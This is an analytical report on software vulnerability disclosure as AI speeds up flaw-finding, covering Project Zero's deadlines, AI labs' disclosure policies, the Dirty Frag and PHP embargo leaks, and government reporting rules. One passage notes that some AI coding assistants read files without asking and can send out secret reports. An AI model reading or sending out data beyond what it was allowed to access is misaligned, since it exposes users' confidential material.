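Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency on 29 July 2025 to shorten the delay between a supplier fixing a flaw and product makers passing the fix on to users. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds the technical details and any code that triggers the flaw. A phone maker that sees a notice about its graphics chip can then ask the chip maker when to expect a fix.

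One objection is that the notice also tells attackers where to look. Willis answers that it contains nothing that would materially help them find the flaw, since every complex product has flaws. That argument was more convincing in 2025. On 30 October 2026 alone, Project Zero reported nine flaws in Apple's software, eight of them in code that handles images. Nine such notices suggest that a search of this code is likely to find flaws, and an attacker with an AI tool can search it with little effort. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks. But attackers hardly needed a notice to learn that image code is a good target, so the extra risk is probably small.

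Bruce Schneier also argued in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that the notices may cause needless alarm because they don't give a flaw's severity. He added that Google gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors.

### What the notices show

The trial has produced a public record of how long vendors take. From June 2025 to July 2026, Project Zero filed about six reports a month. It then filed 30 in August, 11 in September and 23 in October. Apple received 43 of the 64 reports filed in those three months.

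Project Zero lists the flaws it reported from June to December 2025 on one page and those from 2026 on another, which it last updated on 3 November. The medians below leave out one duplicate row and correct one interval that the team miscounted.

| Vendor | Fixes, 2025 reports | Median days | Fixes, 2026 reports | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 | 93.5 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Samsung (phones) | 9 | 54 | 8 | 75.5 |
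| Adobe | 7 | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| Google | 6 | 148.5 | 6 | 43 |
| Apple | 0 | | 11 | 60 |
| Oracle | 0 | | 5 | 36 |
| Linux kernel | 0 | | 5 | 26 |
| Imagination (graphics chips) | 0 | | 4 | 85.5 |
| FreeType (fonts) | 0 | | 4 | 1 |
| All, including others | 37 | 75 | 57 | 42 |

The drop in vendors' median time to fix a flaw, from 75 days to 42 in 2026, may overstate how much they have sped up. The 2026 figure covers only the 57 flaws that vendors had fixed by 3 November. Another 50 were still open, so the slow fixes will enter the count later.

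A fairer test is to take only the reports that have reached a given age and count how many of the flaws vendors fixed in time.

| Deadline | 2026 reports at least that old | Fixed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 (43%) |
| 30 days | 84 | 18 (21%) |

If vendors keep to this year's pace, they will miss more than half of the 60-day deadlines that start in February. But they have some reason to move faster than they did under the old deadline, which gave them 90 days and a grace period.

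Vendors took more than 90 days to fix twelve flaws reported in 2025 and three reported in 2026. Microsoft fixed seven of the twelve between day 92 and day 103, just inside the grace period. Under the November 2026 rule, all seven would have been public before Microsoft's updates came out.

On 3 November, six flaws that Project Zero had reported in 2026 were still unfixed and past their deadlines. One was Samsung's to fix and was two days overdue. The other five were Google's, four in Pixel phones and one in Android, and three of those five had been reported in March. Google wrote in 2015 that it expected to be held to the same standard as everyone else. On this record, its phone teams are doing worse than most of the companies that Project Zero reports to.

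The tables contain little information about the delay that the trial was meant to shorten. The date on which the first known user's device was protected is listed as "Unknown" for 19 of the 37 fixes in the 2025 table and 46 of the 57 in the 2026 table. Nearly all the known dates are for companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that send updates straight to users, so the fix and the protected device share a date. Only one row clearly shows a gap, for a fix that Samsung finished on 7 October 2025 and that reached the Galaxy S24 Ultra phone three weeks later. The notices may still have prompted some downstream companies to ask for fixes, but the data are not enough to tell whether the delay has shrunk.

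### The terms AI laboratories set

Three AI developers that search other people's software have published quite different terms.

| | Google's Big Sleep | OpenAI | Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, and 30 more after a timely fix (July 2025 terms) | None | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest; 14 more on request if a fix is under way |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, under Google's general policy | May publish, no set date | 7 days, and up to 7 more if a fix is under way |
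| Large batches of reports | No stated limit | No stated limit | Tries to agree on a pace with the project first |

Big Sleep is an AI system that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built together. It joined the Reporting Transparency trial in July 2025, when the 90+30 rule still applied. Silvanovich's announcement doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's approach is the most lenient. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says OpenAI leaves its timelines open because it expects its models to find more complex flaws, which may take longer to repair properly. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists exceptions, such as when an attack is in progress or the maintainer doesn't respond or act with enough diligence. These terms help overloaded volunteers, but they also leave slow companies with no deadline to meet.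 Google's researchers worked without deadlines for ten years and got poor results.

Anthropic is instead shortening its deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that other people are finding the same flaws more often, and argues that models can now help write the fixes. The company will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. Once a patch exists, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The new deadlines won't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also promises a suggested patch where possible.

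Anthropic hasn't always enforced its current 90-day deadline. In June, Garrity found ten unpublished flaws that were past the deadline and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch in November, and the company acknowledges that its overdue reports include high- and critical-severity flaws. It is giving the maintainers 30 more days and plans to start publishing in January. Maintainers learn that they can ignore a deadline if the last one passed without consequences, so whether Anthropic publishes in January may matter more than the length of the new deadline.

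Under the two new schedules, Project Zero will give Apple 60 days for most of 2027, while Anthropic will give a pair of volunteers only 30 for a serious flaw. In the Fernpack example, the 30 days would have ended on 5 April and a 14-day extension on 19 April, still a month before the fix.

### The case for much shorter deadlines

In May 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand argued that the 90-day window no longer protects anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes the report that prompted this. Anand had found a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy expensive goods for nothing. The shop replied that ten other people had reported the same flaw in the previous six weeks. Anand wants maintainers to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and fix it immediately. (He also built an attack from a published patch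 in 30 minutes, though that is more an argument for installing patches quickly.)

How much a shorter wait helps depends on how often other people find the same flaw. If they turn up at a steady average rate of *r* per day, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *D* days is

1 − e^(−*rD*)

| Average rate of other finders | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
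|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| One every 90 days | 7% | 28% | 63% |
| One every 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| Ten in six weeks (Anand's case) | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 makes the biggest difference in the middle two rows. If rediscovery is rare, waiting 90 days is fairly safe anyway. If it is as common as in Anand's case, even 30 days is too long, and only a fix within days would help. Nobody has published a good estimate of the rediscovery rate for ordinary software, and Anand's example may be unusual, because a flaw that gives away free goods attracts many people. The ten others who found it also reported it, but an attacker can run the same tools and keep quiet.

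An online shop can repair a flaw in its own website in an afternoon, which protects every customer at once. But most vendors have to build and test an update for many versions and devices. If they can't finish before the deadline, publication reveals the flaw to any attackers who didn't already know about it, without shortening the time that users are exposed.

Project Zero's 2019 argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers is weaker now. It was a good argument when turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skilled work, but AI now does much of that work, which is one of Silvanovich's reasons for changing the rule. The number of unfixed flaws published also might not stay small. If Project Zero had applied a 30-day deadline to the 84 reports from 2026 that were old enough, it would have published 66 of them before the flaws were fixed.

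So the case for 30 days depends on vendors getting much faster. Some already fix flaws quickly. The maintainers of FreeType fixed each of four flaws within four days. Samsung's phone division, by contrast, releases fixes monthly. It did not release fixes for five of the flaws reported to it between 21 July and 3 August until its 6 October update. With a 30-day deadline, a company that releases fixes monthly would have to fix nearly every flaw in the first update after the report, or ship extra updates.

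Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to the deadline could also lead them to put its reports ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, or to decide that the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. Silvanovich's answer is the gradual schedule, which gives vendors until 2028 to improve. This seems reasonable for large companies with paid security teams, which could meet it by adding staff and releasing more often, but it is much less clear what would make volunteers faster.

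### Two hundred reports and three maintainers

Suppose a company's AI tool finds 200 problems in a project with three maintainers, each of whom can spend ten hours a week on security reports. If the mix matched the reports that curl received in 2026, the batch would contain 30 vulnerabilities, 86 ordinary bugs and 84 items that the maintainers reject. If each vulnerability takes 16 hours, each bug four hours and each rejected item one hour, the maintainers would need 908 hours, or about 30 weeks, to handle the whole batch.

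This is an extreme case. The 5,087 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. But some projects received large batches, and other finders may be reporting flaws to the same projects.

| What the finder sends | Last vulnerability fixed | Vulnerabilities unfixed on day 30 | Unfixed on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 at once | Day 212 | 26 | 17 |
| Only the 30 vulnerabilities | Day 112 | 22 | 6 |
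| The 30 vulnerabilities, each with a tested patch and a draft advisory | Day 56 | 14 | 0 |
| All 200, six or seven a week | Day 212 | 26 | 17 |

The third row shows the result if the patch and the advisory cut the work on each vulnerability from 16 hours to eight. In the first row, a 30-day deadline would expose 26 unfixed flaws on a single day, a 90-day deadline would expose 17, and a 180-day deadline would still expose four or five.

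Pacing the reports lets the maintainers deal with each one in the week it arrives and never miss a deadline, but the last row has the same numbers as the first, and they still need 212 days. A deadline starts when the finder sends the report, so a flaw that sits in the finder's files has no deadline, and an attacker can find it just as easily. Pacing therefore has the same effect as a longer deadline, though the maintainers may not know about it. It is still better than publishing 17 unfixed flaws at once, especially if the finder sends the worst ones first and tells the project how many are left.

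The finder can do much more by reducing the work. Checking the findings beforehand and keeping only the vulnerabilities saves 100 days, and good patches save another 56. The 86 ordinary bugs can go to the public bug tracker without a deadline. Only the third row is under 90 days, and even there, a 30-day deadline would expose 14 flaws.

### Should severe flaws have a shorter deadline?

Anthropic will give severe flaws less time than minor ones. curl does almost the opposite, keeping only severe flaws private. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets the deadline, although it reports only flaws with a substantial effect. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much damage an attack does but does not affect whether attackers find the flaw.

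The expected harm from a delay depends on both how likely attackers are to find a flaw and how severe it is. If attackers are equally likely to find two flaws, maintainers should first fix the one that would let an attacker take over a computer. In the three-person project, perhaps three of the 30 vulnerabilities would be severe, since more than 90% of curl's submissions fell below that level. If the maintainers started with those three, they would finish them in 48 hours of work, by day 11. The finder would have to do the ranking, though, because maintainers who spent an hour on each of the 200 reports to find the three would need 47 days, which is longer than the 30-day deadline.

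Tying the deadline to severity also leads to disputes over ratings. Maintainers tend to rate findings lower than Claude does, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. In Garrity's comparison of the two sets of ratings, about 40% of findings would move from a 30-day deadline to a 45-day one. Some maintainers will lower a rating because the model set it too high, and others because they want the extra 15 days. If a maintainer misses both deadlines, the severe flaws become public first. A single deadline for all findings, with the severe flaws at the front of the queue, avoids most of these problems.

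## Keeping a flaw secret while many organizations prepare

Fernpack's fix was public for 14 days before the maker of the backup appliances shipped its update, and until then the hospital had nothing to install. An *embargo* can close this gap. The maintainers tell the appliance maker early, its engineers prepare the update in secret, and both release their fixes on the same day. But more people then know about the flaw before anyone can patch it, and any of them could leak it.

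### How an embargo runs

People usually learn about a flaw in stages. The finder and the maintainers know first. The makers of Linux distributions, such as Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, learn of it next. A distribution bundles thousands of open-source programs into one operating system and sends out updates for all of them, so warning one distributor can protect many servers. Hosting companies, device makers and security companies that can block attacks for their customers are the next to know. Most operators hear about the flaw only when the public does.

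Distributors share a private mailing list for this purpose. A finder or maintainer sends the list a description of the flaw, a patch if there is one, and a proposed release date. Members can build and test their updates but must not ship them before the agreed time, because a new package would reveal the flaw. At that time, the maintainers publish the fix, the distributors release their packages, and someone posts the details to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security.

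The private list accepts embargoes of at most 14 days, according to Dahlman's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). A project that needs three months for a repair must therefore do most of the work before it tells the list. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that projects prepare in advance, including by setting up a private place to write patches and a list of whom to warn.

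The Linux kernel's developers have long preferred to fix flaws in public. They treat a security flaw much like any other bug and put the repair into the public code soon after it works, usually without marking it as a security fix. This requires no secret list or agreed release date, and people who run the newest kernel get the repair quickly. But distributors get little or no head start, and they have to find the important fixes among public changes that attackers also read.

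The custom relies on attackers overlooking one change among thousands. That was a reasonable assumption when someone had to read the changes by hand, but an AI tool can check all of them the day they appear. According to InfoQ, Madhavapeddy argues that such clues also weaken embargoes and wants faster patches and releases.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two kernel flaws in the spring of 2026 showed how little time an embargo may provide. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives this sequence:

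| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late April | The team Xint Code publishes Copy Fail, which it found with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gives an attacker full control of almost any Linux system dating back to 2017. |
| Within days | Iranian attackers use Copy Fail to take over servers and flood other sites with traffic. |
| About a week after Copy Fail | The researcher Hyunwoo Kim has a second flaw, Dirty Frag, and agrees on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributors. |
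| Hours into the embargo | Other people, who have found the same class of flaw on their own, publish it. No distributor has a patch ready. |
| Within 24 hours | Microsoft confirms that attackers are using Dirty Frag. |

This embargo failed because people who had found the flaw themselves published it. They had not promised Kim or the distributors to keep it secret, and they didn't need a leak from anyone on Kim's list.

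Keeping a flaw secret for even five days can be risky. If someone else finds the flaw once every 30 days on average, the chance of that happening in the first 12 hours, as happened to Kim, is less than 2%. Either Kim was very unlucky or, more likely, many people were searching for this kind of flaw at the time, perhaps because Copy Fail had just drawn their attention to the kernel.

### Ten weeks of secrecy for PHP

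PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password.

PHP's maintainers first saw signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. They knew of no practical way to attack it then. Each fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team decided by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure.

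The flaw became urgent in August, when the security firm Calif emailed Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, to ask for an immediate meeting (*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes, 2026). The timeline below also draws on *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026).

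| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins an audit of PHP through OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report attacks with the same underlying cause. |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack. |
| 25 September | PHP's developers open a proposed fix, which eventually changes 390 files. |
| 16 October | The distributor Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night with an AI model. |
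| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details and helps to test the fixes. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE identifiers begin to circulate online. |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes builds that contain the fix. |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned. |

The secret lasted 70 of the planned 72 days before several people revealed parts of it within hours. A Hacker News forum user posted the identifiers and later claimed not to have known about any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted it, as Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked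 alarm in August* (2026).

PHP's developers moved the release to the next day rather than publishing at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. Poireault reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026) that they kept the option of releasing the fix sooner if details came out or attacks began. Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, including some Wikipedia services, whose operators shut them down until they could install the patch, as Sabin reported in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026).

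Chainguard's early release caused the most argument. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said it released early because it had easily found the flaw and built an attack, much had already leaked, and other security companies had reported attacks in progress. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those reports described people probing for the flaw, and that nobody had confirmed a successful attack. He also accused Chainguard of acting without telling the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Barnes sides with Adermann about the probing, because somebody is always probing and no embargo could last if that were enough to end it.

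Lorenc reasonably argued that the flaw was easy to find. But when one distributor releases a fix before the others, it protects its own users and also shows attackers the repair while everyone else is still exposed. In this case everyone else waited more than six hours, and Anand had needed only 30 minutes to turn a patch into an attack. Chainguard made its builds free to all, but few operators could have switched suppliers that morning. The early release may still have done little extra harm, because capable attackers already knew where to look from the previous day's leaks.

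Some people may have known even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was three days before the identifiers spread, so whoever was responsible had found the flaw independently, heard about it from an insider, or was an insider running a test. Several other companies saw attempts before the patches came out, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026).

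### Why PHP's embargo lasted longer

Both Dirty Frag and the PHP flaws had more than one finder. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported to the PHP project and then kept quiet, while the other people who found Dirty Frag's class of flaw published. A maintainer cannot influence a finder who never gets in touch. Patch the Planet probably helped in PHP's case, because it had already put Calif and OpenAI in contact with PHP's developers.

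The PHP flaws were also harder to exploit. Wiz's researchers described an "exceptionally complex chain of steps", and the flaws had existed for decades. Chainguard made its discovery in one evening, but only after a hint about which software to search, which removed much of the work. Even a vague advance notice, such as a researcher saying that something big is coming in PHP, may therefore give someone with an AI tool enough information to find the flaw.

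The timing of each failure mattered more to users than its cause. Distributors had hardly begun work when Dirty Frag became public, so users had nothing to install. PHP's developers had finished the code two days before the identifiers leaked, and users waited 23 hours for the release. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, described the PHP process as a model in some ways, but one that broke down "at the moment of truth". That seems fair, but an embargo failure does the least harm in the last two days.

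### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026) describes its five stages in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

| Stage | Who takes part | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and write and test a fix. AI models search for ways around the fix and for similar flaws. |
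| 2 | Affected organizations that need a head start | Adapt the fix to older releases, test temporary protections, and write filters that block attacks. |
| 3 | Governments | Join the response. |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare for release, once the fix and the publication plan are firm. |
| 5 | All of the above, after release | Publish guidance and help operators install the fix. |

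Early notice depends on whether an organization protects other people, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision and should treat similar organizations alike. Each participant gets only the information its job requires. For example, one might receive signs of an attack to look for in its network logs, while another might receive a working attack to test its defenses.

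The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Most maintainers would probably have trusted Chainguard and watchTowr, and Calif had found the flaw itself, so no rule about early access could have kept Calif from knowing about it. Giving people less information helps more, because someone who writes a filter may not need the patch and can't leak it without having received it.

The plan calls for reconsidering the disclosure date if attackers use the flaw, details leak, a public patch reveals the flaw, or slow repairs raise the risk to users. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about the first condition because one counted attempted attacks and the other required a confirmed success. Maintainers could settle this beforehand by telling each participant what evidence counts and who can change the date.

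OpenAI left open how long such embargoes should last and how to fix old versions that no longer receive updates. A VirusTotal analysis found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which ran versions that PHP no longer supports. An embargo does little for these systems, since PHP prepares no update for them. OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to their own systems should use a flaw to get back in and patch them.

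### How many organizations to tell

Another of OpenAI's questions was how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. A simple model helps. Suppose that each of *n* organizations has the same chance *p* of leaking during the embargo, and that they leak independently of each other. The chance that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Organizations told | Each leaks with 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 5% chance |
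|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Close to 100 vendors took part in the PHP embargo, according to Adermann. Even if each had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, a leak would have been more likely than not.

The risk also depends on how long each organization has to stay quiet. To compare schedules, suppose each organization has a 1-in-2,000 chance of leaking per day (an invented rate) and the embargo lasts 71 days, as PHP's did from the first August report to the release.

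| Who knows | Organization-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 organizations throughout | 710 | 30% |
| 10 throughout, 90 more for the last 5 days | 1,160 | 44% |
| 10 throughout, 90 more for the last 14 days | 1,970 | 63% |
| All 100 throughout | 7,100 | 97% |

Telling the other 90 in the last five days adds 14 percentage points to the risk, while telling them at the start adds 67. A leak in the last five days also does less damage, because the fix is nearly ready. This supports both OpenAI's plan to tell more organizations late and the 14-day limit on the distributors' list. Organizations that need a long time to prepare are an exception, which is presumably why OpenAI includes preparation time in its criteria.

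The benefit of telling one more organization about a flaw shrinks as the list grows, but the added risk of a leak doesn't shrink in the same way. The first few distributors may cover most of the affected servers, while the hundredth company covers few and can leak just as easily. But that company's customers are still worse off if it hears late, and large companies will find it easier than small ones to get on the list, so maintainers need a better reason than size alone for leaving someone out.

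The independence assumption is certainly false. Participants share group chats and hear the same rumors, and in PHP's case several people spoke up within hours of each other. If leaks cluster, the chance of at least one leak in an embargo is lower than the formula gives for the same *p*, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer embargoes. The formula also leaves out people who find the flaw on their own, as with Dirty Frag, where a shorter list would have made no difference.

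### Embargoed reports and public AI services

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense. Maintainers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to help write patches and advisories. The companies that run these services may train models on what users type, so a model might later reveal the secret to another user. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could repeat a discovery made with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

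Dahlman answered that training takes far longer than the 14 days the distributors' list allows, and that it probably wasn't the main worry even over 90 days. The tools on a maintainer's own computer seemed riskier, because some AI coding assistants read files without asking and can send out a secret report that the maintainer never pasted anywhere. Dahlman also opposed giving up embargoes, because publishing a report doesn't produce a fix any sooner and each public alarm pulls maintainers away from other repairs.

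In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) lists colleagues' arguments for current practice. They said that some business contracts promise the AI company won't learn from a customer's text, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that AI services are too slow and expensive for other people to trivially repeat a search.

The six-month delay addresses only one way a secret can get out. The AI company may also store the text, where an employee or an intruder could read it. A maintainer should treat the company as one more organization that could leak the flaw. Maintainers can still use AI tools. PHP's team used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to validate reports and attacks, but OpenAI already knew about the flaw, so this didn't add another organization. A volunteer who pastes the same report into a free chatbot shares it with a company that the project never chose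 to tell.

Stanley had a more practical reason for keeping fewer secrets. His projects received so many reports that handling them all in private led to accidental disclosures. Making a report public also lets more people help with the repair. He decided to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to keep warning colleagues about public AI services.

### Which flaws are worth an embargo

How much it would cost someone else to find a flaw is a reasonable guide to whether it is worth keeping secret. Dahlman separated flaws that a small model can find on a home computer from those that take tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. Secrecy gives organizations little time to prepare for the first kind, but may give them months for the second.

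The cost of finding flaws is falling, though. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which an AI system validated and wrote patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw could let a user with limited rights take over the machine. OpenAI restricts access to its cybersecurity models, so most attackers would find fewer flaws for the same money, but a criminal group could afford to look for a few.

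Distributors could not run a separate embargo for each of these flaws. If they handled ten every two weeks, all 948 would take more than three and a half years. Lorenc says his company already works through hundreds of disclosures a day. The kernel's custom of fixing flaws in public suits this volume, although it gives attackers clues.

Red Hat, one of the largest Linux distributors, defends a slower process. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process that people run on trust, even though AI speeds up finding flaws and building attacks. PHP's first 70 days support this, because rival companies kept the same secret while developers worked out a repair they had failed to find for two years. But trust does not restrain outsiders who find the flaw themselves, and it gets harder to maintain as more organizations are told. A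 process based on trust best suits the few flaws like PHP's, where many organizations have to prepare and outsiders are unlikely to find the flaw before those organizations finish.

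## When and how governments are told

OpenAI's plan for critical flaws brings in governments at the third of five stages, and only if the maintainers agree. In the Fernpack example, no government had a right to know anything. The finder chose to turn to the CERT Coordination Center, which belongs to a federally funded research institute. Under this kind of *voluntary notice*, the finder or vendor decides whether to tell a government, which one, when, and how much. A *legal duty to report* removes most of those choices and penalizes failure to report. The European Union and China both have such a duty, though China's covers far more flaws. The United States relies mainly on voluntary notice.

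### The EU's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main product requirements apply from December 2027, but its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms.

Manufacturers must report any *actively exploited vulnerability* in their products. According to the law firm Freshfields, a flaw counts as actively exploited once reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it on somebody's system without their consent. Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that they find and patch before anyone attacks it, as the private guide cyberresilienceact.eu points out. The probing that Lorenc and Adermann argued about during the PHP release probably wouldn't count either, because a failed attempt doesn't exploit anything.

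The time limits are in Article 14 of the law, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces.

| Time limit | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, with the EU countries where the product is available, if relevant |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any fix or workaround |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the attacker (if known) and the update |

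Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, such as a break-in that could let someone add malicious code to a product. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

If a hospital tells the maker of the backup appliances at nine on a Monday morning that someone has broken in through Fernpack, and sends proof, the early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the fuller notice by nine on Thursday. The company's engineers needed two weeks to ship Fernpack's fix, so the authorities would receive both reports well before customers could install it. A news story can trigger the deadlines just as a complaint can, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

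Fernpack's two volunteers don't sell anything, so they have no duty to report. "Open-source stewards", such as foundations that support software used in commercial products, must report to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Anyone else can report voluntarily. If a finder voluntarily reports an exploited flaw, the authorities must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*.

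A manufacturer files one report through an online platform. It goes to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares the report with its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. It can delay sharing on security grounds, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The European Commission set out the conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

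The platform opened on time. Markovic (2026) reported on 14 September that it was live, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The first version was probably basic. In a February mailing list message, archived as Eclipse Foundation's *CRA updates* (2026), Steffen Zimmermann said ENISA expected to start with a form that people fill in by hand. The interface for companies' software to file reports was still being built. It is hard to judge how well the platform has worked since September because little about its use is public.

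A form may be enough for manufacturers to report exploited flaws to governments. At the usual rate of one exploited flaw in a hundred, this year's 109,000 CVE records should include about 1,100 exploited flaws, or three a day. Governments could receive more reports than that, since several manufacturers may report the same flaw in a shared component. Still, because the duty covers only exploited flaws, manufacturers don't have to report most of the flaws that AI tools find.

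### China's 48-hour rule

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in effect since 1 September 2021, give a company two days to report a vulnerability in one of its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology after learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. The rule therefore covers roughly a hundred times as many flaws as the EU's. Most of them are unknown to attackers when the company reports them, which makes the collection much more valuable to an intelligence service.

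The rule also bars finders from giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If Fernpack's finder had lived in China, she could have written to the maintainers, but she would have broken the rule by turning to the CERT Coordination Center when nobody answered.

In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud followed ordinary coordinated disclosure practice by reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, to the foundation that maintains it. According to Chinese press reports, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

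Some evidence suggests that the reports help Chinese state hackers. In the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's system shares reports with organizations tied to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) judged that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither publication links a particular vulnerability report to a later attack.

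### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

US law does not generally require finders or vendors to tell the government about a flaw. Agencies still learn of many through voluntary reports and their own searches. They then have to decide whether to tell the vendor about each flaw or keep it secret for use in spying and other operations.

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency submits a flaw that the vendor and the public don't know about. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and intercepts communications, runs the secretariat that circulates it. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest. A board that includes the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA then tries to agree,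 and votes if it can't. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and how much harm the government's secrecy could do to American companies and foreign relations. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should normally hear within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

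The NSA has both disclosed and withheld flaws in Microsoft Windows. In January 2020, it announced that it had told Microsoft about an error that let attackers forge the certificates Windows uses to decide which software to trust. According to The Washington Post, it had earlier kept a different Windows flaw secret for more than five years and built an attack called EternalBlue that exploited it. Microsoft patched that flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April. In May, the WannaCry malware used it to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

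Outsiders can't tell how often the board decides to keep a flaw secret. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it withheld. The charter also allows exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations.

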